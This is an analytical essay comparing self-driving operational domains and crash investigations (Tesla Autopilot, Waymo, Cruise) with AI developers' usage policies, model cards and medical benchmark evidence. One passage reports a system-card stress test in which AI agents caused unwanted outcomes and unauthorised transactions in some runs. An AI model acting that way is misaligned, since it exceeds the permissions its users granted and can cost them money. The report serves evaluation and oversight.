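On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on, when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Neither the driver nor the car had braked. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had not designed its system to recognise crossing traffic. None of the other makers that NHTSA asked had designed their emergency braking for it either.

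That weakness matters much less on a road without crossings. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer on highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves only by ramps. US-27A has four lanes and an earth median, but local roads meet it directly. The NTSB calls such instructions soft constraints, and Tesla's were easy to miss because ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and 4 cautions. The software enforced hard constraints on the seat belt, the cruising speed and how long the driver could go without touching the wheel, but none of these prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

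Yet the software did classify roads. It classed the two-lane road where the driver had started as "non-preferred" and held the car to 5 mph over the speed limit there, but it classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph. Tesla therefore had three versions of Autopilot's domain. The manual's version covered limited-access roads, the speed software's also covered at least one highway with crossings, and in practice a driver could use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

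The check on the driver was also weak. Above 45 mph, the car gave its first warning after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, and at lower speeds it usually gave no warning. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the car sensed the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. A UN regulation adopted around the time of the trip required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel.

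The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car driver for inattention caused by overreliance on the automation. It also blamed Autopilot's design, which allowed long periods of inattention and use contrary to Tesla's guidance. Investigators couldn't tell whether the car driver had ignored the guidance or never known of it. The NTSB notes that NHTSA defines misuse as a deliberate choice by someone who understands the system's limits. By that definition, a driver who never read the guidance can take a car far outside its domain without misusing it.

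The board asked six makers (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions the systems were designed for, and asked NHTSA to find a way to verify that they did. Tesla would not have needed new hardware to recognise the type of road, because its cars already had satellite positioning, commercial road data and a camera that read speed signs. After the crash, Tesla made the timing of the hands-off warning depend on the type of road, but it still let drivers switch on Autopilot anywhere with clear lane markings.

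### Two replies and a second crash of the same kind

NHTSA had "no current plans" for such a method. Tesla did not answer for at least two years, according to Fortune (2019). In the meantime, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, with Autopilot on. The highway was not a limited-access road, so a truck could enter it from a farm's private driveway, and one crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph. The driver did not brake or steer away, the trailer sheared off the car's roof, and the driver died.

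In the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the board again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also blamed Tesla for failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for failing to develop a way to verify such limits.

Tesla eventually told the NTSB that domain limits don't apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This is partly right, since a Level 2 driver is still driving, can see the road and is responsible for the car, and ordinary cruise control isn't restricted to motorways either. But drivers can only choose well if they know what the system fails to detect. A driver on US-27A can see that side roads join the highway, but not that the car won't brake for a truck coming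 out of one. Tesla's reply also conflicts with the standard that defines the automation levels, which, as the NTSB pointed out, treats the domain of a Level 2 system as limited.

By February 2021 the NTSB had rated Tesla's response to its recommendation unacceptable and the other five makers' responses acceptable. This suggests that the five competitors found the recommendation reasonable enough to work on. It doesn't prove that their cars' automated steering would not operate on unsuitable roads, because the board was rating the makers' correspondence and had not closed the recommendation for any of the six.

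A lock on the road type would probably have saved the two drivers, since both would have had to steer for themselves, though inattentive people also drive into trucks without any automation. It would not have prevented the March 2018 crash of a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, because the car was on a freeway, where the manual allowed Autosteer. Autopilot steered the car into the paved area between the freeway lanes and an exit ramp, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who died, had probably been playing a game on a phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to the system's limitations, the driver's distraction and overreliance, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver.

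After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to examine whether Autopilot's limits, and drivers' ability to exceed them, posed an unreasonable risk, and NHTSA later did so. The board's older request, for a way to verify limits before anyone crashes, has had less success. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an NTSB summary that the board has updated since September 2024, marks several recommendations as closed, but not that one.

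### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began a new investigation of Autopilot after a series of Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes, and in June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, they used onboard video, event recorders and data logs. The other 510 came from the following year's mandatory crash reports. For these, staff relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some.

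| Group | 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer without realising it | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
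| Too little data, other vehicle at fault, unrelated, or other | 180 | 234 | 414 | 15 |

The agency based its findings on the first three groups, 467 crashes in all. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver would have had to react in the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to measure it. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for more than ten. A car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in five seconds. In a sample of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

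These drivers were meeting Tesla's requirements for showing attention when they crashed. One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the one in Williston. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y traveling at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. Seven years after the Williston crash, Autopilot was still available on roads with cross traffic.

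NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed the case, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and found Tesla an outlier because it combined permissive operation with weak checks on the driver. When a Tesla driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems the agency tested paused and resumed. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", since other makers preferred words like "assist".

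The investigation doesn't establish how much of the harm happened outside the declared domain. Of the 467 crashes, 145 (31%) were low-grip crashes, which NHTSA describes as use outside Tesla's recommendations. The frontal crashes include some on rural highways with crossings and presumably many on freeways, but the published counts don't separate them. The true share would therefore be at least 31% and possibly much higher. Without the miles driven on each kind of road, nobody can calculate how much more dangerous the system was outside its domain than inside.

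Crash rates would help, but Tesla's data have a large gap. According to NHTSA, Tesla's automatic crash reports mostly cover crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Dividing Tesla's count by its mileage and comparing the result with the rate of all police-reported crashes would make an average car look more than five times safer than it is. Other makers relied mainly on customers to tell them about crashes, so comparing their counts with Tesla's would have unfairly made Tesla look worse. NHTSA looked at the circumstances of each crash instead of relying on such a comparison.

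### A recall that left the roads open

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars it had built with Autopilot up to that month. It told NHTSA that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a five-part software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting that makes cruise control switch off with it, so the car slows noticeably |
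| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other controls off the highway |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | More monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shutdowns |
| Warnings are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

The second row concerns the problem the NTSB had raised in 2017. Tesla still let Autopilot work off the highway and only asked drivers to pay closer attention in some of the places where they should not have been using it. A trigger based on traffic lights would not have applied at the farm driveway in Delray Beach, although the other changes might have made that driver more attentive.

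On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons. The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had switched off the steering by accident. The setting meant to prevent crashes of the last kind was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off even while driving. When the agency's test centre covered the cabin camera, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. That test does not show whether the update helped when the camera could see the driver.

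The figure of twenty crashes means little by itself. The earlier review had found 216 crashes of the same three kinds in about a year, or 18 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall would be fewer than five a month. The drop could be a real improvement, or it could reflect a preliminary count, late reports and the gradual rollout of the update. In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed to tell these explanations apart, namely the weekly miles driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy.

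More than two years later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by the end of 2025. That completion rate is excellent, but it doesn't measure whether the remedy reduces crashes. In 2024, Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* of doing "the least possible remedy".

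The same kind of problem has since come up in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also handles city streets. The disputed limit here is visibility. A camera-based system needs to notice when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view, and to warn the driver early. NHTSA (2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did neither until immediately before impact. In further crashes that Tesla disclosed, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a stage that typically comes before a possible recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Visibility is harder to fix than the road problem, which a maker could solve with a map, because the sensor that has to detect the limit is the one that is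 failing.

### When the boundary is in the software

Super Cruise, which General Motors launched on a Cadillac in 2017, is also Level 2, but drivers could initially turn it on only on limited-access highways that GM had mapped. A driver on US-27A or US 441 could not have used it. An infrared camera also tracked the position of the driver's head. In the earlier formula, restricting use to mapped highways reduces q, the share of use outside the domain, to almost zero with respect to road type, but it doesn't change h_in, the rate of harm inside the domain.

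Ford also restricts BlueCruise to mapped highways and monitors the driver with a camera, but some risk remains. NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 after two crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on highways at night, killing three people. Both crashes happened on the kind of road Ford had designed the system for, so they have more in common with Mountain View than with Williston.

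Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the tightest control over where its cars go. Its Level 4 cars drive only in service areas the company has chosen, and passengers cannot order them to go anywhere else. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it can change every car's operating domain at once, without asking individual owners to install an update.

A geofence depends on a map, and roads change. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A second recall in November covered 4,488 cars, after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. With no final fix ready, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways altogether (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The map allowed the cars to drive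 on these freeways, but the cones had changed the current operational domain, and the cars did not respond properly.

Unlike a condition deleted from a manual, this narrower domain really does reduce exposure, because no Waymo car now drives on a freeway.

### Waymo's safety figures and what they can be compared with

In late 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer told The Robot Report that the company's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), written by Waymo employees, gives the same percentage. The journal's reviewers could check the method, and outsiders can check part of the crash count because companies must report crashes to NHTSA. But Waymo supplied the mileage and chose which human drivers to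 compare its cars with.

Choosing a human benchmark is difficult because Waymo drives in particular cities, on streets and in weather it has picked, so a national average would be a poor comparison. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, while a robotaxi records every scrape. Kusano and colleagues adjusted for both problems, but the result depends on the adjustments. A difference as large as 92% is unlikely to come entirely from such choices. The evidence on deaths is thinner. According to NHTSA, Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was then adding about two million a week. At the ordinary American rate, human drivers would have had only about 1.2 deaths over those 100 million miles.

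This evidence does not allow a fair comparison of Waymo and Autopilot. Waymo runs a driverless fleet with trained staff and expensive sensors, mostly on city streets. Autopilot is used by private owners who choose when to switch it on, often for long stretches of highway, and who are supposed to take over when it fails. If Waymo's rate of harm is lower, the fixed service area may explain some of the difference, or the sensors may explain nearly all of it. The evidence does support a narrower conclusion about enforcement, which is that people regularly used Autopilot where Tesla advised against it, while passengers cannot make a Waymo drive outside its limits.

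Measuring the effect of the boundary itself would require changing the boundary and nothing else. Tesla was best placed to do this. It could have sent a road lock to a random half of its cars and compared crashes per mile between the two groups, including miles driven with Autopilot off, since some trips would continue without it.

### School buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, usually with a stop sign extended from its side. In 2025 a Waymo car in Georgia with no safety operator on board stopped for one and then drove around it. The car passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, then went down the side with the extended stop sign, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation that October.

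NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account of the defect, reports that the cars recognised the buses well enough to stop or begin stopping, but in some circumstances set off again before the lights had gone out or the arm had folded back. By any ordinary reading, this happened inside the domain. School buses are a highly predictable part of city traffic, and a robotaxi service that excluded every street where one might appear could operate on few streets in term time.

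Waymo could have excluded certain streets at certain hours. Authorities in Texas asked it to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By the time Waymo filed a voluntary recall in December 2025, every affected car already had the new software.

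The incidents continued after the fix. In January 2026 Waymo cars had further incidents with school buses in Austin, including one with a bus on a special-needs route, and the NTSB began an investigation. On 9 November NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had worked. It said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the remedy complete (Coglianese 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six (St-Pierre 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March. That is somewhat reassuring, but schools were closed for much of those eight months, and a car is cited only if someone catches the violation.

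Twenty-five violations is a small number for a fleet that drives millions of miles a month, and Waymo had reported no injuries when it announced the recall. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but one driver's violation reflects only that driver, while every Waymo with the same software is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo was wrong about its fix even though it owned every car and could study every recording, and a regulator that had accepted its assurance in December would have been wrong too.

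### Cruise and what the regulator didn't hear

Regulators often depend on the company for the facts of a crash. When a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo reported it to NHTSA the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation and said the child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, handled a much worse crash differently. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a standard fallback, meant to leave the car somewhere safer than a traffic lane. The software had misclassified the collision, and the fallback added to her injuries.

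Cruise staff met officials from the California DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended with the first stop, and the DMV learned of the dragging later from another government agency. It then requested the full video, which it received on 13 October. Cruise said it had played the whole video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to show the full video but had internet trouble, and that those who knew about the dragging never mentioned it. They had meant to rely on the video to show what happened.

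On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Federal authorities later penalised it for crash reports that left out the dragging, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

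The Cruise car was on a city street where it was allowed to operate, so the DMV would not have found a problem by checking its declared domain. The department had to judge whether the fallback was safe, and for up to ten days after the meeting Cruise knew more about the fallback than the officials who had licensed the company.

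## What frontier AI developers say their models may be used for

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, publish a usage policy that sets rules for what customers may do with the model. The policy applies to people who use a chatbot and to deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use the model in their own products. A separate document, the system card or model card, describes how the developer tested the model. Developers don't publish anything like DRIVE PILOT's list of roads, speeds and weather. Someone who wants to know whether a use is both allowed and likely to work has to read the policy and the card together, and often the answer isn't in either.

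### Bans, conditions and exceptions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, mainly list forbidden uses, such as weapons development, election interference, real-money gambling and academic dishonesty. Most of these bans concern what the user is trying to do and would make as much sense for a model that never made a mistake.

Two clauses deal more directly with the risk that the model is wrong. OpenAI bars customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also bars them from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and lists twelve such areas as examples, including medicine, credit, housing and migration.

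OpenAI also grants exceptions case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so it resembles an operating domain more closely than the general rules do. But any written terms are part of an agreement with one partner, and OpenAI does not promise to publish them.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) compares it with the previous version and reports that it has 15 sections of prohibitions. The policy also sets conditions for recommendations in eleven "high-risk areas", such as medicine, insurance and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it or it reaches someone who might rely on it. The customer must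 also tell the person affected that AI produced the recommendation.

Anthropic defines its terms in more detail than OpenAI does. A medical recommendation includes diagnosing a condition, changing a dose, and interpreting test results to reach a diagnosis, but not explaining how a treatment works in general or helping a patient understand a diagnosis that a clinician has already given. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the conditions to output that consumers see. The new text has no such limit, so the conditions also apply to an employer that uses Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to rank job applicants internally.

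Anthropic's policy comes closest to defining a driving domain in its rules for machines. These apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone, for example by driving through a shared space or giving a patient a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person steps in or the connection fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state, much as a Level 3 car does when its driver doesn't respond. Either the equipment or a controller independent of the model must enforce any limits on speed, force, dose or operating area. The NTSB would call these hard constraints, but Anthropic leaves the numbers to the customer, who decides, for example, what speed is safe for a warehouse robot.

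Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a single clause on high-stakes decisions, which bans automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains, such as healthcare and employment, without human supervision. Under the policy's broad exceptions, Google may allow a prohibited use for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

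The table compares the three companies' rules on high-stakes advice and decisions.

| Developer | What triggers the rule | Who must review | Duty to disclose AI | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High-stakes actions in sensitive areas; tools that give others licensed advice | A human; a licensed professional for licensed advice | None in this clause | Case by case, for approved partners |
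| Anthropic | Recommendations in 11 areas | A qualified person who can change the result | Yes | Four kinds of wholly favourable decision need no review; some government contracts differ |
| Google | Automated decisions that harm individual rights | A human "supervision" requirement, undefined | None in this clause | Education, science, art or public benefit |

A company's product terms can be stricter than its general policy. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred developers from using Gemini models in clinical practice, to provide medical advice, or in any way that needs clearance from a medical device regulator. The 2025 version still barred clinical practice and medical advice. Under the general policy alone, a doctor could use Gemini in a clinic as long as a human supervised the decisions. Google also offers separate models for health developers, which come with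 their own *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). A clinic would therefore have to work out which document applied to know what was allowed.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, which lets anyone run these open-weight models on their own computers. Users may never open an account with the developer, so limits on use depend largely on the licence that comes with the download.

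DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases most of its models under its own licence with a list of use restrictions attached, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Its distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output, are covered by both the permissive MIT licence and the terms of the model DeepSeek started from. Two DeepSeek models that do similar work can therefore have different restrictions.

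Alibaba, another Chinese company, has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that these terms legally rule out a separate list of forbidden uses. American courts have also been sceptical of online terms that a user neither saw nor accepted. Alibaba does not mention the policy in Qwen's model cards, so a hospital could download Qwen and comply fully with its licence without learning that the policy exists.

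Meta avoids this conflict by building its usage policy into the licence for its Llama models. But copyright requires a human author, and no court has settled whether it protects model weights, so a licence that depends on copyright may be harder to enforce than it looks.

To see how common such restrictions are, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 (21.2%) referred to a usage policy. The researchers left out Qwen's policy because neither its model cards nor its licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting them would have raised the share to about 40%. The lower figure is the better guide for users who read only what comes with the download.

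The number of safety-related keywords in a model card had almost no relation to the model's downloads and depended mainly on which company wrote the card. Keywords are a crude measure of documentation quality, since a card can mention bias without describing any. But the researchers also found that safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without specifying the tests or the failures observed, so a deployer can't tell from these warnings which uses are outside the model's limits.

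Interest in restrictive licences has grown nonetheless. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues built a tool that generates licences with clauses on how a model may be used. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), they analysed more than 300 licences that people had made with it, along with the licences of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. They concluded that tools to track whether people follow such clauses are urgently needed.

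### What a list of prohibitions leaves out

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that five developers had in force in November 2025 and sorted the clauses into 15 categories. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. Only DeepSeek had no specific requirements for high-stakes uses, although it did restrict professional advice given without a professional's input.

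These counts favour Anthropic and OpenAI, because the researchers took the categories from those two companies' terms. Google's count also looks too low. Its policy, unchanged since December 2024, forbids content that violates privacy rights or facilitates malware, yet the comparison leaves Google blank under privacy and computer systems. The ranking is weak evidence of which company is safest.

Fourteen of the fifteen categories are prohibitions, and the fifteenth covers extra requirements for high-risk uses. None covers the conditions in which a developer has shown that its model works, although such conditions are the main content of a driving domain.

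The difference matters most for uses that nobody thought to list, which a list of prohibitions permits by default, as the Catapult paper pointed out for cars. In the earlier notation, a usage policy is the set of uses for which no prohibition F holds:

P = {x : not F₁(x) and not F₂(x) and … and not Fₙ(x)}

A car maker tries to limit its automated driving system to conditions in which someone has tested it. An AI developer's list of prohibited uses does nothing to limit a model's permitted uses to those someone has tested.

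An app that identifies wild mushrooms from a photo and tells people whether they can eat them would probably break none of the three companies' rules, because it gives no advice that requires a licence and makes no decision about anyone's credit, housing or medical care. A wrong answer could kill someone, but none of those rules requires the app's maker to test the model on mushrooms first.

Developers can also change which uses they class as high-risk without new evidence about performance. Until 12 November 2026, Anthropic classed automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use that needed human review and disclosure. Rijo notes that the new policy drops it from the high-risk list. A news site that used the same Claude model on 11 and 12 November would have moved from high-risk to ordinary use, with the same chance of printing an error. Anthropic may have decided that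 the old rule was too broad, which is a reasonable judgement about harm but not evidence of how often the model gets a story wrong.

Many clauses would also fail ISO's requirement that boundaries be objective. For example, OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional. A doctor might read every answer, check one in a hundred, or approve the tool's design once and check nothing afterward. A deployer can argue that any of these is appropriate. Anthropic requires medical recommendations to be reviewed before delivery, which rules out the last two.

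### What developers publish about where their models work

System cards and product pages come closer to describing where a model works, but they mostly describe its strengths. The intended-use section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a model older than the current Gemini 4, lists four: agentic performance (carrying out tasks with tools), advanced coding, work with long or mixed-media inputs, and algorithm development. For known limitations and acceptable use, readers have to consult the previous model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A car maker that reused the previous model's list of limits would have to assure a regulator that they still applied.

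Anthropic's product page for its newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes uses in more detail. It recommends the model for six kinds of work: coding, running teams of AI agents, scientific research, data analysis, finance, and design for 3D and hardware. The page also has a table of test results, but the tests match these uses only loosely. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on one software engineering test and 49.1% on another, so "coding" covers tasks with quite different chances of success. The only score for robotics, which the page lists under design, is 64.9% in a simulation. The table has no row specifically for finance, although Anthropic's own policy treats personal investment advice as high-risk.

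Anthropic builds some limits into the product. When a safeguard flags a question about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model usually answers instead, although vetted professionals can apply for wider access. These limits exist to prevent deliberate harm, not to keep the model away from subjects it handles badly. Fable is very good at both cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, describes that model as available for "general use" apart from such restricted tasks.

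OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more useful on weaknesses and test conditions. In one set of tests, OpenAI tried to provoke mistakes by giving the model ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. With the default confirmation rules, 3.0% of runs ended in an unwanted outcome, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Unauthorised transactions occurred in 4.3% of the runs that tested for them. A company that wants an AI agent to handle purchases should therefore still limit the agent's spending.

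But a deployer can't use these figures as failure rates for its own office, or as estimates of either harm rate in the earlier formula, inside the domain or outside it. OpenAI warns that it built many of its tests from unusually difficult cases, and that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also runs many safety tests without the safeguards that protect the finished product. Both choices are sensible for comparing models, since easy tests would show little difference.

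The evidence behind a score is also hard for outsiders to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their models. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This matters for claims about what a model may be used for, because a model that saw a medical test's questions in training may score well on the test but do worse with actual patients.

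The average score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. The researchers changed the questions substantially, which may explain part of the fall, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports the decline and adds that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on tests of responsible AI.

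Five of the index's 100 indicators concern usage policies. They cover who may use the model, which uses the developer allows, restricts or forbids, how and how often it enforces the policy, and whether the rules differ by region. American companies scored slightly higher overall than others, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens after release, including their usage policies. A company can earn all five points by disclosing this information, without any evidence that its model works in the uses it allows.

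### A medical clause rewritten as an operating domain

Medicine is a good test of how far the published evidence goes, because developers restrict medical advice and also publish a lot about how their models handle it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's short clause on licensed advice gave legal and medical advice as examples, according to the website Practice Source, but the current version no longer names them. On this subject, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions only that the company clarified its requirements for high-stakes uses.

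An operating domain for one medical use might read as follows. A licensed clinician in a primary-care clinic may use GPT-6 Astra, in English, for a second opinion on the diagnosis and treatment of an adult with a common complaint. The clinician types in notes from the visit, and the model has no access to patient records or other tools. The clinician reviews the answer before telling the patient anything. The domain excludes pregnancy, emergencies, cancer drugs and any question that depends on reading a scan.

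OpenAI has not published such a domain. The table shows how much of this invented one its system card could support.

| Field | Entry in the example | Does the card supply evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Yes: the scores are for this model |
| User | Licensed clinician | Partly: one test covers clinicians' questions, but not what clinicians do with the answers |
| Task | Second opinion in primary care | Partly: overall scores, with none for this task |
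| Language | English | No: no health scores by language |
| Reviewer | The clinician, before the patient hears anything | No: the tests grade the model's answer alone |
| Tools | Typed notes only | Partly: the tests grade chat answers, but not in a working clinic |
| Excluded cases | Pregnancy, emergencies, cancer drugs, scans | No: no scores for these cases |

The evidence for the task comes from HealthBench, a set of public tests in which graders mark open-ended answers against a list of criteria. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer answers can satisfy more criteria without being more useful, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

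A score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 64.7% of the answers were safe, and scores vary widely between versions of the test. Astra scored 58.3 on the original HealthBench, 36.6 on a harder version and 95.5 on a version called Consensus. Without a defined task, a company advertising the model for medicine could quote the 95.5 and a critic the 36.6, and both would be correct. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up the tests incorrectly, which is another reason for caution.

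The empty reviewer field matters most, since OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on a professional to catch the model's mistakes. If the model gives harmful advice in a share e of cases and the clinician catches a share c of those, harmful advice reaches patients in e × (1 − c) of cases. With made-up figures of 4% for e and 75% for c, that is 1%. If clinicians come to trust the model and catch only 25%, the share rises to 3%, although the model hasn't changed. The drivers in the Autopilot crashes showed how this can happen. A better model might even make the problem worse, because reviewers would see fewer mistakes. HealthBench provides some evidence about how often a model gives harmful advice, but not about how often clinicians catch it.

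At least one study of clinicians working with a model helps to fill that gap. In a live study with Penda Health, a primary-care provider in Kenya, an assistant built on OpenAI's technology reduced errors in both diagnosis and treatment, according to HIT Consultant (2026). This is much closer to the example than any HealthBench score, because clinicians used the assistant in routine care. But HIT Consultant is a trade publication, and it was reporting on an OpenAI product launch in January 2026, eight months before GPT-6 Astra came out. The result supports the use of an earlier system in one provider's clinics. A deployer would need new evidence to extend it to Astra in a British surgery or an American hospital, or at least an argument that the differences don't matter.

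Anthropic's clause would fill in more of the form as a rule, because it specifies a qualified reviewer and when the review must happen. It wouldn't supply the missing evidence, and the benchmark table for Fable 5.2 has no test of medical advice. Anthropic also waives human review when a decision goes wholly in the patient's favour, such as when an insurer approves care that a clinician has ordered. This exemption makes sense if the clinician's order was sound, since a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money. The exemption is also commercially convenient for Anthropic, which, as Davidson and colleagues point out, launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026 and promoted it for reviewing such requests for approval.

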